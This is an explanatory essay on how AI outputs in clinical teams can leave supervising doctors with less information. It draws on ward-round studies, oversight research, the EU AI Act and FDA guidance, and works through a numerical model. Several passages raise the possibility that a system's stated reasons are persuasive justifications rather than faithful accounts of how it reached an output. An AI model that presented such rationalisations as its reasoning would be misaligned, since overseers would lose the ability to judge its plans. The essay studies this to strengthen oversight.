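# How AI outputs affect the information available to human overseers in teams

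## What human oversight is and what a supervisor needs to know

Human oversight means making a person answerable for a decision that someone else, or a machine, has prepared, and giving that person a chance to correct it. The practice is much older than AI. Hospitals, law firms and government departments depend on senior staff to approve work that junior staff prepare. In writing about AI, oversight usually means a "human in the loop", one person who looks at a system's output and can reject it. In many workplaces, though, the supervisor (the person answerable for the decision) never uses the software and learns about the result from a colleague who does. It is an open question whether AI outputs leave that supervisor knowing more or less about the case.

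### One patient, two presentations

In an invented but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman comes into hospital overnight, short of breath and slightly feverish. A junior doctor takes her history, examines her, and in the morning presents the case to the consultant, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's care. The junior thinks it is pneumonia and wants to carry on with antibiotics. The consultant asks what else she considered. She says she considered a clot in the lung, but the chest X-ray has a shadow that fits an infection. He asks about the legs. She hesitates, then says the left calf looked a little bigger than the right, but the patient told her it had been like that since a knee operation. Lung clots often start in the leg, so he goes to look at the calf himself and orders a scan.

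Now suppose the hospital has installed software that transcribes the admission interview, searches the electronic record and drafts an assessment. The junior reads the draft, finds nothing wrong with it and presents from it. The diagnosis is pneumonia, supported by the temperature and the X-ray, and the draft includes a line that the patient reports no leg swelling. That line accurately records what she said, since she thinks her leg is normal. The consultant hears an account with no hesitation in it. He has less reason to ask about the legs, though he may still do so, and the junior, who did examine them, may still remember the calf. The draft could also help the consultant, because the software searched the whole record and might have found a clot from twelve years ago, mentioned in a clinic letter that the junior never opened.

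Here, an account is whatever a team member tells the supervisor about a case, in speech or writing, including the reasons for the plan. A warning sign is something in the account that prompts the supervisor to check further, such as a junior member's hesitation.

### A definition that turns on information

*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) studied how clinical teams in England and Wales oversee decisions, using a definition of oversight adapted from Virginia Dignum's work on responsible AI. Under their definition, oversight needs some means of ensuring "shared awareness of the situation", so that the decision-maker has "sufficient information at the time they must intervene".

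The consultant has the same authority in both versions of the case. He can overrule the junior, change the antibiotic or order the scan. But in one version he knows more when he has to decide, and on this definition that is enough to make that version better overseen. Timing also matters, because if he reads about the calf in the notes two days later, he learns about it too late to use it in his decision.

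"Sufficient" is hard to define. It has to mean enough for the consultant to tell whether to step in, because if it meant everything the junior knows, there would be no point in having a junior. Morgan and colleagues call the boundaries of sufficient information and shared awareness a significant challenge. The consultant also can't sense that he is missing something. Without the hesitation about the calf, he would feel just as well informed as he did with it. Warning signs matter so much because they are often the only indication that the information so far is not sufficient.

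### Why supervisors cannot redo the work

Supervisors don't redo a junior's work, even though that would be the simplest way to be sure of it. Part of the reason is that delegation has its own purposes. According to Morgan and colleagues, it saves senior time, coordinates a team, brings in different kinds of expertise and trains future seniors. Responsibility still stays concentrated, in that every patient admitted to an NHS hospital has a named responsible consultant, although the junior and the other professionals keep some liability for their own part.

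The other reason is time. *Time Spent on Medical Round Activities, Distance Walked, and Time-Motion* followed ten medical rounds at a general hospital in Qatar. The rounds covered 159 patients in 40.8 hours, with a median of 14 patients per round and about 12 minutes of direct contact with each. At that rate, direct contact with 14 patients takes almost three hours, even with the overnight work already done.

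Surgeons have even less time. *The Longest Way Round Is The Shortest Way Home*, a review of surgical ward rounds, gives figures showing that surgeons spend an average of 48 minutes on rounds in a working day of nearly nine and a half hours, and that the average patient gets under two and a half minutes at the bedside. Guidelines recommend nine or ten minutes, which would make a round of 20 patients last about three and a half hours, but the review notes that this recommendation probably comes from medical rounds and may not suit surgical ones. *Perception versus reality* describes an American intensive care unit where teams averaged 12.75 patients and 73% of the trainees who answered a survey said rounds lasted 90 minutes or more. A two-hour round would allow a little over nine minutes per patient, including teaching.

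These numbers come from a handful of settings, and some were observed while others were recalled. All are on the order of minutes per patient, for work that took the junior much of a night.

### Four ways to find things out

Within those minutes the consultant has four sources of information: the account, answers to his questions, the written record and a direct check.

The junior's account takes the least time for what it covers. *The learners' perspective on internal medicine ward rounds* cites an earlier study in which 75% of senior doctors and 89% of residents wanted new cases presented in five minutes or less. To be that brief, the junior has to choose what to include, and she will leave out the calf if she thinks it is irrelevant.

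Supervisors can correct for this by asking questions, because they then choose the subject. A question takes seconds to ask, and the answer gives the supervisor both the fact itself and a sense of how well the junior understands her own plan. Morgan and colleagues describe seniors questioning juniors thoroughly to test their knowledge and their recommendations, and they count the junior's ability to express uncertainty and explain her reasoning as a component of oversight. They also note that harsh questioning can make juniors reluctant to speak up. Questioning works only if the person answering is present and did the thinking, or at least followed it.

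The consultant can read the written record at any hour without anyone else present, and a doctor on the next shift who inherits the plan may have little else to go on. Most of the work falls on the writer. In the surgical figures above, documentation and administration took 2 hours 3 minutes of the day, more than the 1 hour 47 minutes spent operating, so software that drafts notes has an obvious appeal. But readers can't ask a record follow-up questions, and if it doesn't mention the calf, they won't learn about it by rereading.

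A direct check means examining the patient, opening the scan or finding the old clinic letter. It is the only one of the four sources that doesn't pass through the junior or the software first. It also takes the longest, from two and a half to twelve minutes a patient on the figures above, not counting any walking between wards. Supervisors therefore have to ration direct checks, and they use the quicker sources to decide where to make them. In the first version of the case, the consultant learned from five minutes of talk which leg to look at.

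### What AI systems put in front of a team

AI outputs enter this arrangement in several forms, and they differ in what a supervisor would need in order to check them.

| Output | What the consultant would receive | What he could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number or a band, such as "high risk of sepsis" | The readings that went into it, and how often such scores prove right |
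| Recommendation | One course of action, or a ranked list of antibiotics | The guideline or studies behind it, and how this patient fits them |
| Drafted note | A record of the admission in the usual format | The recording, the junior's memory, the patient |
| Summary | One page in place of years of records | The original letters and results |
| Report from an AI agent | A history, assessment and plan from a system that interviewed the patient | The transcript and the patient |

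The last form changes the team most. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) presents g-AMIE, a system that takes a history by conversation (with actors playing the patients) and withholds medical advice. It then writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which covers the patient's reports, the examiner's findings, the assessment and the plan. A primary care physician later reviews the note in an interface called the clinician cockpit, and remains accountable for the diagnosis and care. The physician can do the review at a convenient time, but there is no junior colleague who was in the room and can answer questions.

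Even a risk score, the smallest of these outputs, can be hard to interpret. The NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, which interviewed people about clinicians' confidence in AI, point out that doctors may treat a score or a suggested diagnosis as something like an opinion, the end of the reasoning process, whereas a blood result is clearly an input to it. A doctor weighs a blood result together with everything else about the patient, but a score may already include some or all of that other information. If the consultant doesn't know whether the software took the knee operation into account, he can't tell whether adjusting the score for it would count it twice. Some of the interviewees suggested treating AI output like a report from an outside specialist who has seen some but not all of the relevant information. That rule seems sensible, but it depends on knowing which information the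 software had.

### Opaque and pre-packaged outputs

An AI output can leave a supervisor without enough reasons in two separate ways, which are easy to confuse.

An output is opaque when the people using it can't find out what it is based on. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the example of a model that estimates a high sepsis risk with no clear rationale. A junior doctor can't explain that estimate to the consultant, however long they talk. Software that adds an explanation may not help either. Health Education England describes a tool for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that highlights the areas that mattered to its prediction. It highlights the same areas for most patients, whether or not the lung has collapsed.

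An output is pre-packaged when it arrives as a finished recommendation, note or summary, without the evidence and the rejected options behind it. For example, the drafted pneumonia assessment gives a diagnosis and a plan but doesn't mention the clot that somebody should have considered.

The sepsis score would not be pre-packaged if it appeared on the same screen as the patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, with a list of other conditions that could explain them. The team would then have the evidence and the alternatives, but no way to learn how the model got from those readings to the score. The pneumonia draft would not be opaque if each sentence linked to the line of the transcript or record it rests on, and the software reached the diagnosis by applying the criteria of a published guideline one by one. Anyone who followed the links could then see the grounds for the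 diagnosis, although the consultant listening to the presentation would still hear none of them. An output can also be both pre-packaged and opaque, as when a deep-learning model issues only a single treatment recommendation.

More time helps with a pre-packaged output because someone can go back and unpack it, though doing so uses up some of the minutes the software saved. An opaque output can't be unpacked even with more time, so the supervisor has to check the patient directly or rely on evidence about how often the system is right in general.

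### How the law describes sufficient information

The current text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the organisation that deploys it. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on automated output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

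Most of that is knowledge about the system. Interpreting the output correctly comes closest to requiring knowledge about the patient, but Article 14 doesn't specify how much of the evidence in a given case an overseer needs to do this. It requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

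None of this binds hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that trade associations lobbied for devices to be regulated only under their own sector's rules, but the final compromise did not adopt this. Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

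The US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The fourth condition, the independent-review test, is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it. The agency regulates software that fails this test as a medical device.

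FDA (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a 6 January version, lists what the professional should get: the intended use and patients, the inputs, a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and information about the particular patient, including any missing data. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most decision-relevant material first. The guidance is not binding, but it is much more concrete than Article 14, mostly because of its examples.

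One program, which lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, passes because it identifies the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their criteria and flags any expected data missing from the record. Another, which lists follow-up options after a mammogram, fails. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and state its purpose and intended users clearly, but it is opaque in the sense used above because the doctor can't see which information from the record it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

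FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Its examples of a device include a sepsis alarm. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the 2026 revision dropped most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, and added time pressure and the level of automation to the discussion of the fourth. That seems the right place for them, since a basis that a supervisor has no time to read is of little use.

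The FDA's test focuses on the professional who uses the software, who in the hospital case is the junior doctor. Her screen could show every input and every guideline criterion, which would satisfy the test. She could still give the consultant a five-minute account without mentioning the calf.

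## Why AI outputs might leave supervisors with less information

Many proposals for better oversight are framed around one clinician and one system, as the FDA's test is. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) warns that clinician review of outputs works only if clinicians can understand the system and use it appropriately. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, who name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A consultant could meet all four and still not hear about the calf, because none of the conditions concerns what a colleague tells him.

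### Ostrom's rules on a hospital ward

Morgan and colleagues start from the team instead. They borrow a framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishing villages, irrigation societies and other groups manage the resources they share, and who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Ostrom wanted to compare very different groups, so she broke each one down into the rules its members actually follow, which may not match the written ones. There are seven kinds:

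- Position rules create the roles, such as consultant, junior doctor and pharmacist.
- Boundary rules settle who can enter or leave a role, and how.
- Choice rules settle what a person in a role may, must or must not do.
- Aggregation rules settle how several people's choices combine into one decision.
- Information rules settle what each participant can know, and who tells whom.
- Payoff rules attach rewards and penalties to actions and results.
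- Scope rules limit the outcomes that the group can bring about.

Four of these bear most directly on what the consultant learns.

On a hospital ward, the rules for sharing information are largely unwritten. For example, anyone who has seen something worrying is expected to speak up. Morgan and colleagues find that clinical oversight relies heavily on explanation and questioning to bring out vital information. If they are right, written records and direct checks can't easily make up for poorer discussion, because the consultant uses the discussion to decide what to check. They see a risk that AI will overwhelm the team with material, which they call "infobesity", and lead the team to rule out options too early.

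A consultant makes the final decision by combining what the junior doctor, the nurse, the pharmacist and perhaps a radiologist tell him, so the rules for combining their opinions matter. Much of the value of these opinions comes from each person having looked at the patient separately. If the nurse and the junior each noticed that the patient was getting worse, the consultant has two observations. There is no settled rule for how much weight he should give an AI output. If the software recommends antibiotics and the junior agrees, he may count two opinions in favour, although the junior may not have had an opinion before she read the screen.

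The boundary rules for people are strict. A junior doctor in Britain must have a medical degree and register with the General Medical Council, and then works under supervision for years. Morgan and colleagues describe clinical oversight as nested within these training requirements. The consultant therefore knows roughly what a second-year doctor can do, and after a month of ward rounds also knows what this particular doctor tends to miss.

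Software is vetted differently. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's account, in which federal agencies set national standards and hospitals test systems in their own clinics, which takes a lot of expertise, infrastructure and staff. Price also notes that current FDA guidance leaves significant responsibility with individual clinicians. None of this gives the consultant the kind of familiarity he has with his junior, and a software update can make what he does know out of date.

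AI drafts also affect the boundary rules, though more slowly, because presenting cases is part of how juniors become consultants. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a circle in which people who over-rely on automation lose skills, and then become worse at judging when to rely on it. A junior who spends her training reading out drafts may later have to supervise others who do the same.

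On payoff rules, Morgan and colleagues count professional bodies and legal liability as additional levers of oversight. A junior who presents a plan she hasn't thought through risks embarrassment in front of the team, and a complaint to her regulator if the plan harms someone. The software faces neither risk, and it may also change what is at stake for her. She will find it hard to justify wrongly overruling a system with a good record, whereas if she follows it and it is wrong, she is not alone in the mistake. The safest course for her may be to pass on the recommendation and keep her doubts to herself, even though the consultant needs to hear them.

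It is unknown how much any of this happens. Morgan and colleagues drew their clinical case from existing literature, call it a high-level example, and ask for empirical research. They did not measure what consultants learn with and without AI. Their analysis is a good guide to where a loss might occur, but it can't show how large the loss is or whether gains elsewhere outweigh it.

### How an account loses information

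"Less information" covers several different failures, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that an AI system may give supervisors its conclusion without its reasons. Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who favours one treatment and then consults a very accurate black-box system, which recommends another. She can either keep to her own choice, knowing it is less likely to be right, or switch without learning what was wrong with her judgement. They quote Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's description of such a disagreement as "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

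In a companion case, the doctor can see how the system reached its recommendation. It gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, so she looks into that and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the system had been wrong, she would still have known which fact to check. A consultant who hears that the software and the junior doctor disagree, and why, also learns what to check. If nobody can tell him why, he can only choose between them or examine the patient himself.

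The junior may also relay a plan she can't defend. If the consultant asks why she chose this antibiotic, she may say the software recommended it. That answer is honest and may even help him, since her not knowing why is a good reason to look more closely. But she may not want to admit that she doesn't know. Lim and colleagues mention that a doctor might fill the gap with her own explanation, and so deceive herself and her patient. A junior in front of her whole team has a strong incentive to do this, and the consultant would then hear a fluent reason that played no part in the choice. This can happen even when the software isn't opaque, if she never followed the links to its sources.

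Polished text can also hide a junior's doubt. When the junior writes her own note, some of her uncertainty gets into it. She puts a question mark before a diagnosis, or writes that the left calf is "slightly larger" and that the patient says it always has been. The next section describes research on cues like these in trainees' accounts. A drafting system can produce the same even prose whether the evidence is overwhelming or thin, and the junior who reads it out takes on its tone.

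Sometimes, though, an account contains no doubt because nobody had any. If the junior doctor sees an AI's suggestion of pneumonia before she examines the patient, she may ask about the cough and never check the legs for signs of a clot. Doctors call this premature closure, and they were prone to it long before AI. In one respect it does more damage than polished text, because good questioning can bring out a doubt the junior left unspoken but can't recover an observation nobody made, so the consultant would have to think of the clot himself.

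An output can also be too long, even if everything in it is true and relevant. The consultant has between two and twelve minutes for the patient, and the letter about a clot twelve years ago helps only if he gets to it. Beyond some length, adding material means he takes in less. This makes the other problems harder to fix, because links to sources, lists of rejected diagnoses and details of how the developers tested the system would supply missing reasons but also make the output longer.

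Finally, the junior and the consultant may consult the same system and repeat its error. Suppose, using invented figures, that two doctors each miss one clot in five, for unrelated reasons. They would both miss the same clot one time in 25. If both simply follow software that misses one clot in five, they will both miss it one time in five, and the second opinion will add confidence without catching any more clots.

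Most of these mechanisms could also leave supervisors with more information. Software can list a diagnosis that the junior never considered, or pick out the one letter that matters from forty pages of notes. Lim and colleagues give the example of a nurse who has a gut feeling that a breathless patient is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why. A system that points to the breathing pattern gives her a reason she can pass on to a doctor. Which effect is larger depends on how often an account prompts a check when the plan is wrong.

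### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the accuracy of the plans, the warning signs in the accounts and the time for checking combine.

A consultant hears 100 plans, of which 10 are wrong. He has time for 15 direct checks, and a check always reveals whether the plan is right. He first checks the plans whose accounts contain a warning sign, then uses any remaining checks on a random selection of the others.

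| Account the consultant hears | Wrong plans | Wrong plans with a warning sign | Right plans with a warning sign | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's own | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| AI-drafted | 10 | 1.5 | 9 | about 8 |
| AI-drafted, and AI halves the errors | 5 | 0.75 | 9.5 | about 4 |
| AI output that shows its evidence | 10 | 8 | 9 | about 3 |

When the consultant reads the junior's own account, 15 plans carry a warning sign, and the consultant checks all of them. Nine are fine and six are wrong. Four other errors pass.

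The AI-drafted account raises just as many false alarms but reveals far fewer errors, 1.5 on average. That makes 10.5 plans with a warning sign, which leaves 4.5 spare checks. The other 89.5 plans include 8.5 wrong ones, so he catches another 4.5 × 8.5 / 89.5, or about 0.4, with the spare checks. In total he catches about two errors and misses eight. If he ignored the accounts and checked 15 plans at random, he would miss 8.5, so the AI-drafted accounts are almost useless for finding errors. To get back to missing only four, he would need about 58 checks. At the twelve minutes per patient recorded in the Qatar study, that would take more than eleven hours instead of three.

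Suppose the AI also improves the plans, so that only five are wrong, while warning signs appear at the same rates. About four errors pass, the same number as before the software arrived, because the better plans offset the worse accounts. With both the better plans and the junior's old rate of warning signs, only about two would pass.

In the last row, the AI output includes its evidence, and eight of the ten wrong plans now have a warning sign. With the nine false alarms, that makes 17 plans to check, two more than he has time for. He checks 15, finds about seven errors and lets about three through. This is the best result in the table, even though the plans are no more accurate.

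For readers who want to try other numbers, let *N* be the number of plans, *w* the number of wrong ones, *s* the share of wrong plans with a warning sign, *f* the share of right plans with one, and *c* the number of checks. The number of plans with a warning sign is

*F* = *sw* + *f*(*N* − *w*).

If *F* is no larger than *c*, the expected number of errors that pass is

(1 − *s*)*w* × [1 − (*c* − *F*)/(*N* − *F*)].

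If *F* is larger than *c*, it is *w*(1 − *sc*/*F*).

The consultant would have trouble telling the second row from the third. He notices about 10.5 warning signs and finds two errors in the second row, and notices about 10 and finds one in the third. He used to notice 15 and find six, so in both rows the juniors' work seems to have improved a great deal. But the work improved only in the third row, and in the second it is as bad as before. The difference shows up only among the plans he had no reason to check, where nearly 10% are wrong in the second row and about 5% in the third. To detect this difference, a hospital would have to check a random sample of plans whose accounts raised no concern, which nobody on a busy ward would do unprompted.

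Real checks miss some errors, and some errors matter much more than others. But the result depends mostly on the assumption that the share of wrong plans with warning signs falls from 60% to 15%, and research needs to measure the actual drop.

### Relying on accuracy alone

Some philosophers and doctors think this concern with reasons is misplaced. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the best-known version of their argument, made by the philosopher Alex John London, and then answers it. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium for half a century although it is still unclear why it steadies mood. In this argument, such treatments are justified because they work when tested, and a good explanation can't replace testing. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy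 for breast cancer because they had a plausible theory of why removing more tissue should help, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate and have no demonstrated benefit to make up for it. The public may agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to prioritize explanation over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

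Bjerring and Busch go further in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, arguing that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems. A consultant who insisted on reasons before accepting a verdict would then be putting his own wish for an explanation ahead of the patient's interests.

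Nor can designers easily escape the choice by adding explanations to an accurate black box. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called current methods for doing this a "false hope" in the title of a 2021 paper, and would rather see thorough validation. Hatherley and colleagues cite that paper and accept much of the criticism. An explanation that a second program adds afterwards only approximates what the model did. If it highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees with the model still has little reason to change her mind. (Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors have a section of their own below.)

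The best argument for judging AI outputs by their accuracy alone is quite strong. A consultant uses a laboratory analyser's known error rate to decide how far to trust its results, without needing an explanation for each one. Perhaps he should treat a well-tested AI system the same way.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because people have to interpret its output and act on it. Experts sometimes reject software that outperforms them, and they seem more likely to do so when they find it opaque, in which case its accuracy is wasted. Accuracy also may not be what users most want. In one study they cite, some participants wanted a tool for pathologists only to point out suspicious areas, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that the trade-off between accuracy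 and interpretability is largely a myth for the kind of structured data common in medicine, where simple models can do about as well as deep neural networks.

They argue that accuracy shouldn't always take priority, but they don't ask hospitals to give up black boxes. Lim and colleagues likewise claim only that transparency is one reason for a hospital to prefer a system, and that gains in accuracy could outweigh it.

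These replies mostly concern the person using the software. The supervisor's position suggests a better reply. A junior doctor who prescribes aspirin can't explain its chemistry in full, but she can say that this patient should have it because he has had a heart attack and has never had an ulcer. The consultant asks for that kind of reason and can check it against the facts about the patient. An opaque recommendation doesn't include one. A track record is no substitute, because knowing that 90 plans in 100 are right doesn't help the consultant work out which ten to check.

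A model's track record also applies only to the question it was tested on. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct for the hospitals in the data, because they usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" would have harmed them. London's side can reasonably answer that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task on which it was validated. That advice is hard to follow when a consultant hears the rating from a junior who may not know what that task was.

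London's argument still holds if the accuracy is high enough. In the worked example, software that cut wrong plans to fewer than five in 100 would beat the junior's own account, even though its drafts gave hardly any warning. The dispute is therefore partly about numbers. To settle it, researchers would have to compare teams using the most accurate system available with teams using a somewhat less accurate one that gives its reasons. They would have to count the errors that reach patients after the consultant's review or, better, measure the harm to patients. Testing the software alone or surveying doctors about whether they like explanations wouldn't be enough.

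### Colleagues are opaque too

Another objection is that the comparison overstates how much supervisors learn from human colleagues. John Zerilli and co-authors, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning, and that they hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. The junior may have settled on pneumonia because she saw three cases last week, and only then noticed that the X-ray fitted. Experienced clinicians, like the nurse with the gut feeling, often can't say how they reached a conclusion. Hesitation is poor evidence too, because a nervous junior hesitates over good plans. If consultants have always worked with colleagues whose minds they can't inspect, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

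Much of this is true, but it matters less than it seems to. The junior's account can help the consultant even if every reason in it is a rationalisation, as long as it tends to sound different when the plan is wrong. In the worked example, her warning signs are six times as common in wrong plans as in right ones, so a warning sign raises the chance that a plan is wrong from 10% to 40%. When AI drafts the account, a warning sign raises it only to about 14%, which is barely worth acting on.

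Lim and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is how a system actually reached its output, from a justification, which is a reason to think the output is correct. They discuss a proposal for a second AI system that writes plausible justifications for whatever the main system recommends, and they compare it to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician can argue equally well for a right or a wrong plan, so a consultant overseeing the doctor can't tell whether her plan is right from how convincing his arguments are.

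They also quote Uwe Peters, who argues that people tend to assume that anyone who gives reasons will act in line with them, and that software that gives reasons could exploit this assumption. The assumption is often fair for a junior colleague, because she has to face the same consultant the next day.

However, Lim and colleagues grant that a justifying system could be very valuable if it reasoned well and pointed out the main system's probable mistakes. In the worked example, such a system would raise warning signs in the right places, and it wouldn't matter much that it gave its reasons afterwards.

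A fairly simple study could show whether a junior doctor's own account or an AI-drafted one is more informative. Researchers would collect cases in which later events had shown the plan to be right or wrong, obtain both accounts for each case, and ask senior doctors to mark anything that would make them check further. The shares of wrong and right plans they marked would provide real numbers for the second and third columns of the table above. If juniors hesitated as often over good plans as over bad ones, the case for protecting their accounts would be much weaker.

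### Questioning the software and reading its logs

The most practical objection is that AI can answer a consultant's questions too, in some ways better than a tired junior doctor. The junior goes home after the night shift and by the afternoon has forgotten what the patient said about her leg. The junior may also be afraid of the consultant. Software is available at any hour and answers the twentieth question as readily as the first. It can log every record it searched and every word of the interview, which no consultant ever had from a junior. Many language models also write reasoning text before or alongside an answer, and the consultant could read that too.

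When an output is pre-packaged but not opaque, the consultant can ask the AI which letter a sentence came from, or which other diagnoses fit the same findings, and get the missing evidence in seconds. With a system like g-AMIE, he can read the whole interview.

But the supervisor has to know what to ask, and he has 14 patients to see and no reason to suspect a problem with this one. The software also has only the information somebody entered. If he asks about the legs, it will repeat the patient's denial, and the log will show the same thing. Only the junior noticed the calf, so the supervisor would do better to ask her, provided she still examines patients and forms her own view.

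If the system is opaque, its answers may also be arguments meant to persuade rather than accounts of how it reached its conclusions. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a model's reasoning text matches the process behind its answer. Asking the system that produced a plan to defend it is also a poor second opinion because, as noted above, the defense may share the plan's errors.

People usually read logs after something has gone wrong, which is often too late for the case recorded, but logs can still help with later cases. A hospital that reviewed its logs every month might discover that its software does badly with patients who have had knee surgery, and the consultant would then know to check those patients' legs whatever the account said.

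An experiment could compare the two kinds of questioning. Researchers would plant errors in a set of cases, give each consultant ten minutes per case, and have some question the junior, some question the software and some do both. They would then count the errors each group found in the same time. A hospital could learn something with less effort from its own systems, most of which record who opens what. If consultants hardly ever open a transcript before they approve a plan, having the transcript available makes little difference to their decisions.

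## What supervisors learn from colleagues when no AI is involved

The worked example in the last section assumed that six in ten wrong plans come with a warning sign when the junior doctor gives her own account. That figure was invented, and studies of teams without AI don't supply the real one. They do record what makes supervisors decide to check, which facts teams mention or leave unsaid, and what happened to error rates when hospitals had doctors review each other's work more closely.

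### Routine, responsive and backstage oversight

In 2007 Tara Kennedy, Lorelei Lingard and colleagues published fieldwork on 12 teaching teams in the emergency departments and general medical wards of two Canadian academic hospitals. They observed the teams, which had 88 members in total, for 216 hours. They also interviewed 65 people: 12 senior physicians, 28 residents (doctors in specialist training), 17 medical students and 8 nurses. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from field notes and transcripts instead of testing an existing hypothesis.

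Researchers found three kinds of oversight, and PSNet's *Clinical oversight*, a summary on a patient safety website, gives an example of each. Routine oversight is monitoring the supervisor plans in advance, such as the daily round. In responsive oversight, the supervisor double-checks a patient's condition in response to a concern. Backstage oversight happens without the trainee's knowledge, as when a senior doctor looks up a patient's laboratory values alone. If a case is beyond the trainee's ability, the supervisor stops overseeing and treats the patient directly.

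Routine oversight triggers responsive oversight when it shows the supervisor something that worries him. In the invented case of the woman with suspected pneumonia, the morning presentation is routine, the junior's hesitation about the leg is the concern, and the consultant's examination of the calf is the response. Backstage oversight gives the consultant some protection when the presentation raises no concern, because it doesn't depend on what the junior chooses to say. But in this case he would be reading the record, which had nothing about the calf.

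*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of how doctors learn on the job, found that supervisors more often monitor trainees' work indirectly than by watching it, and that they seldom observe trainees informally just to teach them. Like Kennedy and colleagues, the review describes supervisors becoming more vigilant after routine monitoring raises a concern.

The fieldwork showed that this sequence happens on real wards and provided categories for later research. It didn't count how often a concern led to a check, or how often the check found something wrong.

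### What supervisors listen for

Kennedy, Lingard and two co-authors then asked how a supervisor decides that a trainee can safely work alone. For *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008) they combined the ward observations with 36 in-depth interviews built around short videos. Supervisors considered four things:

- knowledge and skill
- discernment of limitations, which means knowing when a problem is beyond you
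- truthfulness
- conscientiousness

Only the first of these is medical competence in the usual sense. The other three affect how far the supervisor can rely on what the trainee tells him. A consultant can work with a junior who doesn't know much about lung clots if she says so, because he then knows where to help. A junior who reports that the legs were normal without having looked at them causes him more trouble, however much she knows.

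Supervisors can't observe truthfulness directly, and the study found that they relied on language cues as evidence of trustworthiness. The way a trainee speaks therefore affects how far they trust her, apart from the facts she reports. If a supervisor judges a plan partly by how much he trusts the trainee presenting it, then anything that changes her language also changes his judgement of the plan, even if the facts stay the same.

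Supervisors also look for such evidence. *Questioning Competence* (2007), by members of the same group, analysed recordings of 26 case presentations in emergency medicine and sorted the senior doctors' questions into three types. Clarifying questions check that the supervisor has understood the case. Probing questions test the trainee's understanding of the case or the knowledge behind it. Challenging questions dispute something she has assumed. The consultant might ask which leg was bigger, then what else would make a clot likely, and then why she believes the knee operation explains the swelling. The study linked challenging questions, and probing questions about the case itself, to the assessment of competence.

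*Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* (Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 family doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. The "red flags" that made them wary of a resident were poor clinical reasoning, overconfidence, failure to see that a case was serious, and questions below the level they expected. One supervisor said he hesitated to trust a fourth-year resident who had asked something a second-year should have known.

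All of these supervisors decided gradually how much to trust a resident. They described a "gray zone" in which they kept revising their opinion as they learned more from the resident's consultations, notes and case discussions, and from patients and other staff. This took time, and the programme gave each pair only three months together, so the resident was about to leave by the time the supervisor knew how far to rely on that resident's confidence.

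Some supervisors also admitted to what they called "fake trust". They let trainees work independently despite their doubts, because there were too many patients to do otherwise. They had noticed a reason to check and didn't act on it, so a better account would not have helped much unless they also had more time.

All 20 participants worked at one academy, where 21 other novices did not take part. A colleague interviewed the participants, and nobody observed them at work, so the study is evidence about what they believe influences them, and they may be mistaken.

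### Facts that only one person holds

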